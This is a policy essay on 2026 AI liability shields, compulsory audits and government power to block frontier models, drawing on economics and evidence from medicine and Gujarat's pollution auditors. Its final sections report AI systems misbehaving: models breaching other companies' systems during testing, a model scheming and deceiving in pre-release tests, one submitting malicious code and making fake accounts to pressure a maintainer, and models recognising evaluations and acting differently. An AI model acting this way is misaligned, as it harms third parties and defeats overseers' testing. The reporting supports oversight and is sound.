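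Review can also come too late. A lender can reverse a loan denial a month later, but the applicant may have lost the house by then. An employer that has already hired someone else usually can't give the rejected applicant the job. Review after a car hits a pedestrian or a chatbot encourages a suicide can only help protect other people.

Reviews could still help companies and regulators find group-wide faults. If reviewers overturned 24 refusals and 20 came from one neighborhood, the lender would have good reason to examine its software. Colorado makes companies keep compliance records for three years but doesn't expressly require them to look for such patterns. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year on lawsuits and the time given to companies to fix violations, but not on how many people asked for a review or how many decisions changed. Including those two numbers in the report,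 broken down by type of decision and reason for reversal, would cost little and would give Colorado its first evidence of whether the right to a review helps anyone.

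## Protection from lawsuits in exchange for safety reports or audits

Colorado's 2024 law offered companies a presumption of reasonable care, but only when the state's attorney general sued them. An Illinois bill would have protected AI developers from lawsuits by people their systems injured if the developers published two safety documents. A California bill would have given the same protection to developers that got a certificate from a private organization. The Illinois bill stalled in May 2026. The California bill became law in September, but the final version only treats an audit as relevant evidence in court. No general protection of this kind for AI developers appears to have taken effect, so the evidence on how it would affect safety comes from economic theory and from other fields, mainly medicine.

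### The harms and conditions in SB 3444

State senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. PPC Land (2026) reports that these developers would probably include OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

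The shield covers only "critical harms", in which a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A model that helped a terrorist grow a pathogen could meet the first condition, and an agent that broke into hospital computers and shut them down could meet the second.

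This threshold could have meant that a developer owed less for a worse disaster. If a model helped someone release a toxin that killed 90 people and seriously injured nobody else, the families could sue the developer for negligence, but if the toxin killed 110, the developer could be immune.

To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model. It must also have published a transparency report at release, summarizing its test results and what it did about the risks it found.

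The bill sets no minimum level of safety. The developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, and has to give only an "illustrative summary" of what it might do if a model crosses one. It must disclose whether it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use any. It can also redact trade secrets. The protocol has to describe how the developer will watch for critical harm after release, but to be protected from lawsuits, the developer has to follow the protocol only before release. A developer that promised to monitor its model and then stopped would apparently have stayed protected, unless a court found it reckless.

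Developers could also skip both documents for a new model if they didn't reasonably foresee a material difference from one they had already evaluated. They could instead write a similar protocol and either accept the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or let a federal agency test their models. Either route would have brought in more outside scrutiny. OpenAI had already asked California's governor for similar options in an August 2025 letter, Lehane's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

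The condition about recklessness could discourage testing, because a developer is usually reckless only if it knew about a serious risk and ignored it. A developer that tests thoroughly, finds a danger and releases the model anyway may lose its protection from lawsuits. If it runs only a few easy tests, it is less likely to learn of a danger that could be used to show it was reckless.

### OpenAI's change of position

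OpenAI supported the bill in testimony and press statements. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its policy team argued that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land. Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on a company's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness holds developers to a very low standard.

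Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief from liability. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the bill, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question didn't mention the conditions a developer would have to meet, so the figure is a poor guide to what people thought of SB 3444.

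In May OpenAI told Illinois senators, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", referring to the bill's shield against lawsuits. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a news report on this testimony. In the report, Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that the company had been silent about the shield. This explanation is hard to accept, because the shield was the bill's main provision. SB 3444 didn't require developers to publish anything, and a developer that published no protocol would only have gone without the shield.

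OpenAI and Anthropic then both supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits. The governor signed it on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that SB 3444 had gone back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, and it doesn't appear to have advanced since.

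### California's SB 813, from immunity to evidence

The California bill originally offered much broader protection from lawsuits. In the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a certificate would have been an affirmative defense, which defeats a claim once the defendant proves it. The defense would have covered personal injury and property damage of any size, with an exception only for intentional misconduct.

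It would also have protected companies that merely used certified AI. In the committee's example, a company buys certified self-driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. When a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from the fleet company or the software developer. A family whose child died after a certified chatbot encouraged suicide would also have been unable to recover damages.

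The committee's analysts also distrusted the certifiers. Developers could have chosen among them, which would have given certifiers a reason to lower their standards to win business. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had used reasonable care. Companies that used the system lost their protection. The change may have weakened developers' protection more than it seems, because an injured person who sues for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless. Under the amended bill, that person could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence against it, which they would have needed anyway. The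 presumption would have helped developers more if it were read to require evidence that outweighed the certificate.

The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee on May 23, 2025 (Plural Policy's *SB 813*, 2025). It returned in January 2026 with a state commission and "independent verification organizations", or IVOs (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813*, 2026), but without the presumption. In July an Assembly committee added the sentence about lawsuits that is in the final law (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the commission.

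Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of the bill on September 9, 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Companies don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through this process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

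That sentence changes little, because California courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety practices. The Consumer Attorneys of California made this point when it opposed the original shield. The sentence may still help a company present its audit to a jury, since a judge would find it harder to exclude evidence that is relevant by statute.

The wording refers to whether an audit happened, not to its findings. Suppose an auditor warns a developer that its suicide safeguards fail in long conversations, the developer does nothing, and a user dies. The developer could cite the audit as a sign of care, but the family could use it to show that the developer knew about the fault, so jurors would need to hear the findings. It is also unclear which audits the sentence covers, because legislators removed the commission that would have written detailed standards for them.

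### The RISE Act and the Texas defense

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would offer narrower protection. It would cover a developer when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its AI to serve a client and an error harms that client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish documents on how the model works, how it is meant to behave and how the developer tested it, and keep them up to date. The bill would not protect developers from claims of recklessness or willful misconduct. It doesn't appear to have become law.

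The argument for the RISE Act is that trained professionals can judge the AI's advice and are already liable for malpractice. Better documentation would help them judge it. But in the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT's advice, even doctors trained in AI did much worse when some of the recommendations were wrong. The RISE Act would leave those doctors solely liable for a mistake that the developer could have fixed once for every user.

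Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, among other things. A company has a defense against penalties if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, for example. It also has a defense if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognized framework, such as the AI risk management guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

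It is better to reward a company for finding its own faults than for publishing a report. However, the Texas act's defense doesn't protect a company from an injured person's ordinary negligence claim, because only the attorney general can enforce the act. The act also punishes mostly intentional wrongdoing, so a company that makes an honest mistake has little need for the defense.

### What a $10 million precaution is worth to a developer

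In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways to make people take care: liability, which makes them pay after they cause harm, and regulation, which sets rules beforehand. Liability has the advantage when companies know more than the government about their risks, and it can be cheaper to run because courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Regulation has the advantage when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell's analysis suggests using both for AI, because developers know far more than regulators about their models but could also cause more damage than they can pay for.

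Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $10 million precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution prevents $20 million of harm on average, which is 2% of $1 billion. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take the precaution, because doing so saves it $10 million on average. A developer that has earned protection from lawsuits with a cheap report owes nothing whether or not it takes the precaution, so liability gives it no reason to spend the $10 million, though it might still do so to protect its reputation.

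Full liability can also fail to make a developer take the precaution. A developer that could pay only $300 million before going bankrupt would save $6 million by taking it, which is less than the precaution would cost. The threat of a lawsuit would be enough only if the developer could pay at least $500 million. A law requiring the precaution could change the decisions of both the poorer developer and the shielded one, provided that the regulator knew about the precaution and checked that they took it.

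The chance of losing in court matters in the same way. The probabilities below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of having to pay after harm | Most the developer can pay | Saved by the precaution | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 100% | $1 billion | $20 million | Yes |
| Audit counts as evidence | 80% | $1 billion | $16 million | Yes |
| Strong presumption of care | 40% | $1 billion | $8 million | No |
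| Shield earned by a cheap report | 0% | $1 billion | $0 | No |
| Full liability, poorer developer | 100% | $300 million | $6 million | No |

These figures hold only if the developer is equally likely to have to pay whether or not it was careful. Under negligence law, a developer that took the precaution should owe nothing, so it could save up to $30 million (3% of $1 billion). The poorer developer would save at most $9 million and would still decline the precaution.

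A shield can encourage a precaution if developers must take that precaution to qualify. If only developers that spent the $10 million qualified, a developer facing $30 million of expected liability would spend it. But the shield would discourage further precautions. Suppose a second precaution costs $2 million and halves the remaining 1% risk, preventing another $5 million of harm on average. A developer would take it if fully liable but not if shielded. This is why Shavell argued that meeting a regulation should not automatically excuse a company from liability. California's Senate analysts similarly objected that SB 813 would set a "ceiling", with developers doing just enough to keep their certificates.

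Compulsory insurance could bring the poorer developer's incentives closer to those of a rich one. If it had to insure the other $700 million, a premium that just covered the insurer's expected losses would be $21 million without the precaution and $7 million with it. The precaution would then save the developer $14 million in premiums as well as the $6 million it saves directly, which makes up the full $20 million. PPC Land reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico an insurance requirement would be a decent step, because insurers would then try to work out the real risks. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. They would also need to be able to tell whether the developer had really taken the precaution.

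People sometimes cite nuclear power as a precedent, because US law requires nuclear plants to carry insurance and limits what the industry has to pay. But a plant also needs a license and must follow detailed safety rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with lawmakers on stricter liability bills, objects that copying only the government's protection would give up on reducing the risk. SB 3444 had the same gap, since it limited liability without giving a regulator any power over the model.

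### How courts treat safety standards

A company that follows a recognized safety standard can already cite that in its defense, even where no statute protects it from lawsuits. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed published court decisions on technologies ranging from railroads to digital platforms. It found that following a standard is "almost never conclusive" and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to make a company liable. Courts ask whether the standard applies to this defendant and this risk, whether it reflects what people knew at the time, and whether an expert can explain it reliably.

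A 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, shows why courts are cautious about deferring to industry standards. Two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Most tugs didn't carry them, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers could also neglect sensible precautions if they wrote a weak standard and all followed it.

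Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards mainly as evidence. Unusually, organizations are writing these standards before there have been many accidents to learn from, which gives judges less reason to trust them. The final version of SB 813 is close to how courts already use standards, but the first version would have ordered them to stop using standards that way. Legislatures can give such an order because, as Hurwitz and Lu find, courts make the final decision on liability unless a law expressly takes that power away.

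The survey covers fairly few published decisions. Most lawsuits settle, and published decisions wouldn't show whether companies with strong compliance records pay less to settle. The survey also can't show whether standards prevented any injuries.

### Evidence from medicine and data security

The closest test of whether legal protection changes behavior comes from medicine. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Michael Frakes studied states that stopped judging doctors by local custom and began judging them by national practice. The gap between those states and the rest of the country in how often doctors used certain procedures shrank by 30–50%, so doctors evidently respond to the standard a court will apply. But Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health, so an AI standard might not reduce harm even if it is widely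 followed.

A legal shield for doctors who follow medical guidelines might matter less in court than its supporters or opponents expect. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that such a shield would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in about 1% of them. They saw more promise in using a shield to persuade doctors to follow guidelines that prevent injuries. SB 3444 would have affected a much larger share of the claims it covered, because any frontier developer could have qualified by publishing its own documents.

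The best evidence for liability shields comes from the US military's health system, where active-duty patients can't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals but their family members can. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber used this difference, together with hospital closures that moved patients to civilian care, to estimate that immunity cut spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Other research suggests that lawsuits prevent injuries. Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals increased after five states capped some malpractice damages, and Rogers found that serious adverse events involving medical devices fell after manufacturers lost a legal defense.

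Applying the military result to AI developers without the rest of that system would be a mistake. Military doctors need licenses, work under senior staff who can discipline them, and meet the patients they might hurt. A frontier developer in Illinois would have been protected from lawsuits with hardly any of these checks. The hospital studies also measure fairly common injuries, so they can't show how immunity would affect the risk of a disaster that might happen once in 30 years.

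Tying legal protection to one precaution may lead companies to neglect others. Many US states excuse a company from telling customers about a data breach if it had encrypted the data. Miller and Tucker's *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011) found that US hospitals that adopted encryption didn't have fewer publicized data losses, and that losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Encryption doesn't stop a dishonest employee who has the password, and managers may have become less careful once they had it. The study can't separate the effect of the legal exemption from that of the software, but an AI developer could similarly concentrate on the tests that earn a certificate and neglect other precautions.

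Ohio's 2018 data protection law is closer to the California idea, because it gives companies that follow a recognized security framework a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches. No study seems to have established whether breaches fell in Ohio compared with other states, although the law should have been a good test.

### Proposals to increase liability

Some lawmakers want to make AI developers easier to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced the day after SB 3444, would let people sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken written promises. A company that made a major change to someone else's system could be liable as if it were the developer. The federal AI LEAD Act of 2025 would also treat AI systems as products. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future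 of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, with safe harbors for weaker or narrower ones. Protection would depend on the kind of system a developer builds rather than on its safety documentation.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule, but when a model does something that closely resembles a crime or a deliberate injury, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong. SB 3444 would instead have protected the developer when a model acting on its own did something criminal and the damage was large enough. Ramakrishnan's rule seems fairer, since outsiders can rarely discover which training or testing decision led to the behavior.

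But strict liability may lead developers to hold back useful products, because they would pay for every harm and collect only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. Even under strict liability, a bankrupt company can't pay damages. Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases to deal with this. If a developer's carelessness injured one person but could easily have killed thousands, the court would make it pay extra for that risk while it still had the money. This could work well for dangers that cause smaller accidents first, but not if the first accident is catastrophic.

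### The best case for a shield

Supporters of liability shields are right that developers can't know today which tests a jury will consider reasonable in five years. That uncertainty might lead a developer to waste money on tests that look good in court or to keep a useful product off the market. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that voluntary certification would provide a predictable framework without heavy regulation, but it also warns lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be. If the standard turns out to be wrong, a shield still protects the company, and people injured by its product bear the loss.

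Protection from lawsuits could also persuade companies to accept outside checks. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, described certification in Axios' *Bill spotlight* as creating "a system of less risk than the industry standard" in exchange for some legal protection. Without that exchange, California's law gives developers little reason to hire an IVO, because the audit costs money and an injured person might use a bad result against the company. If few developers volunteer, the state's criteria for auditors will go mostly unused.

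But industry groups that would have benefited from the 2025 bill's shield, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. They complained that its terms were vague and that it kept industry out of the certifying bodies. Their opposition suggests that legal protection alone may not be enough to get companies to volunteer. Cheaper insurance, or government contracts reserved for companies with a good audit, could also reward companies without taking anything away from injured people. A state can also require the audit, as Illinois now does.

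The most persuasive reason for some kind of shield from lawsuits is that developers may write fewer incident reports if the reports can help someone sue them. The first version of SB 813 would have required certified developers to tell their certifier about risks and incidents. But removing liability for the injury itself gives up a great deal to get that information. US aviation uses a much narrower protection. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA program can generally avoid a fine or suspension, but the program doesn't stop injured passengers from suing.

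A law on AI could similarly keep voluntary incident reports out of court while letting injured people use the logs, test results and internal messages the developer would have had anyway. Injured people would lose one useful document, but other developers and regulators would learn about the fault sooner. To prevent abuse, the protection should apply only to reports the developer files promptly, and not to facts it leaves out of them.

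## Compulsory audits and government power to block frontier models

California lets AI developers decide whether to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will require the largest ones to hire one every year from January 1, 2028, and several federal proposals would also let the government block a model it considers too dangerous. No audit under the Illinois law has taken place yet. The law lets developers choose and pay their auditors. The best evidence on how to make audits work comes from factories in India, where auditors reported much more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

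### The Illinois law

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties, including the audit, apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

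The law deals with catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. It would not cover a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide.

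From 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the danger thresholds the developer chooses for itself, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

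Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. In August 2026, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Illinois would probably not require a report of such a breach unless it injured someone or involved certain kinds of deception.

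Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and describes any material deviations. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

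The law firm Akerman points out that the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own protocols, and that SB 315 does not, on its face, let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. Passing this audit therefore doesn't establish that a model is safe. A developer could set a dangerously high threshold for help with biological weapons, follow it, and pass. But the audit could catch a developer that skipped promised tests to release a model sooner.

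Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours, so the publicity from a bad audit may worry it more than the fine. Compliance doesn't appear to protect companies from lawsuits, since the version of the bill that passed the state Senate, published by the Illinois General Assembly, left existing legal rights and remedies in place.

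### Disclosure without an audit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act use nearly the same definitions and also require large developers to publish a safety framework. The main difference is that neither requires an outside audit.

| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
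| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Without audits, California and New York depend more on employees, journalists and their own investigators to discover when a developer has broken its promises. Employees may be afraid to report a skipped test, and outsiders will seldom know about it.

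As with Waymo's cars, comparing states would show little about what the audit adds, because developers release the same models nationwide. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could avoid the audit by leaving Illinois.

### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that large developers would need an audit every six months from a federally licensed independent verification organization, the kind of auditor that California plans to designate under SB 813. The verifier would judge whether the developer had complied and whether its precautions were adequate. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that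 the draft would protect verifiers from liability, which could make them easier to recruit but would also give them less reason to be careful.

Obernolte and Trahan developed the draft's frontier provisions into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on July 23. The bill would require a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions were adequate.

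The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a sensible goal but a very hard test to apply, because a verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, with no accepted method for estimating either. The bill does give verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

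The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that violated such an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges (PolicyRisk's *HR9925*). The bill went to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)) and doesn't appear to have advanced since.

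Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September that would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and let the government block a release (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). They had not published a text, and they had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

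Anthropic has lobbied for its own bill. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. A developer could pay its evaluators if this didn't affect their independence. The final step in stopping a model would reportedly be a court order.

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' December report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before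 it is settled what the auditors should check.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Size of the developer | Licensed verifiers on safety, and courts on violations | Audits every six months, and fines of up to $1 million a day per violation | Overrides laws specifically on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Size for audits, and imminent catastrophic risk for emergency orders | Auditors and verifiers, and the Commerce Secretary for orders | Yearly audits, and suspension or restriction of a model | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
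| Senate draft | An advanced model that the government judges unsafe | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Blocked release | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Commerce, and reportedly a court | Blocked release | Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model |
| White House accord | A company's voluntary agreement | The company, which hires its own auditor | No legal penalty | None by itself |

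Supporters of a federal law argue that developers need one standard instead of fifty (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). A single standard would save developers some work, but the three existing state laws are already very similar. Overriding them would also be risky if the federal replacement were weak, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes that criticism in its title. If Congress overrode Illinois's audit requirement and then gave the new office too little money or staff, developers could face less outside checking than under Illinois law alone. Illinois's approach is safer because the state will accept compliance with a federal standard only if that standard requires audits at least as strict as its own.

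### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, economists report a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Just under half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

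1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, while other factories paid about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the ordinary factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but when the researchers had engineers recheck a sample, 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of the readings as just below the limit, where they would have attracted little attention from the regulator. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors probably made up their numbers.

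Across all pollutants, auditors of the ordinary factories falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system than in the comparison group. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty comparison factories. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

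Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator usually reserved its toughest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the pollution limit. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report and didn't clean up much. Better audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### From factories to AI developers

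Illinois's law has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Gujarat already recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing a factory more than three years in a row and could ban those that filed false reports. Auditors still filed false reports, which is a reason to doubt that the FRONTIER Act's licenses would be enough without rechecks. New York's weakly enforced hiring audits have a similar problem.

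Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat system without a new source of money. Large developers must already pay fees toward the cost of running the law. The state could add the audit's cost to those fees, choose a qualified auditor by lot and have a second team repeat some of the work. If the second team rechecked a random 20% of an auditor's findings, an auditor who falsified ten findings would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). The chance would be only 20% for a single false finding, so the team should always recheck the most important findings.

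The results might not carry over to AI, though, because a factory's pollution is much easier to measure. Two engineers can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their readings with a legal limit. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring how readily a model would help someone build a weapon. A second team could expose invented results by rerunning a developer's tests on a stored copy of the model, but if the tests were poor, both teams would reach the same wrong answer.

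A lottery would also be harder to run with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors. Some auditors might lack the expertise for a particular model, and developers would worry about giving trade secrets to a company they hadn't chosen. A short list of vetted auditors would solve much of this. Legislators should be wary of adopting only one of the four changes, because the experiment tested them together. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but they expected some of the other changes to fail on their own. For example, random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

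The regulators' powers also differ. Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment, while Illinois can mainly impose modest fines. If honest reports work only when penalties follow, the audits would do more good alongside a power to restrict dangerous models.

### What tests before release can miss

Tests before release have found serious faults. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often in tests, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic said it had since addressed the underlying problem. Testing should work this way, but Anthropic was free to ignore the advice.

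The US government tests some models too. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with developers to evaluate models before release, according to CGTN (2026). A passing result is much weaker evidence than a failing one, partly because a model may recognize that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5.

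Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 90% of tests, evaluators who run 1,000 tests will see about two failures instead of 20. A new version that differed only in recognizing more tests would look safer.

Some recent improvements in safety tests are hard to interpret. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may behave differently when they suspect a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the institute's December report, found that models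 increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so evaluators will have fewer chances to see whether a model suspects a test.

Tests of a model, like test miles for driverless cars, can be too few to reveal rare dangers. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests will probably miss it, but a million real tasks will produce about 100 dangerous actions.

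The standards for these tests are also new, and developers and evaluators haven't agreed on how hard to try to provoke a dangerous answer or what score should stop a release. A developer can pass a weak test without hiding anything. Testing can also cause harm, as the breaches at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI showed. A power to block releases would not have prevented them, because they happened during testing. Rules on containment would be more relevant, as would a power that covers internal use, like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

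### Evaluators inside the companies

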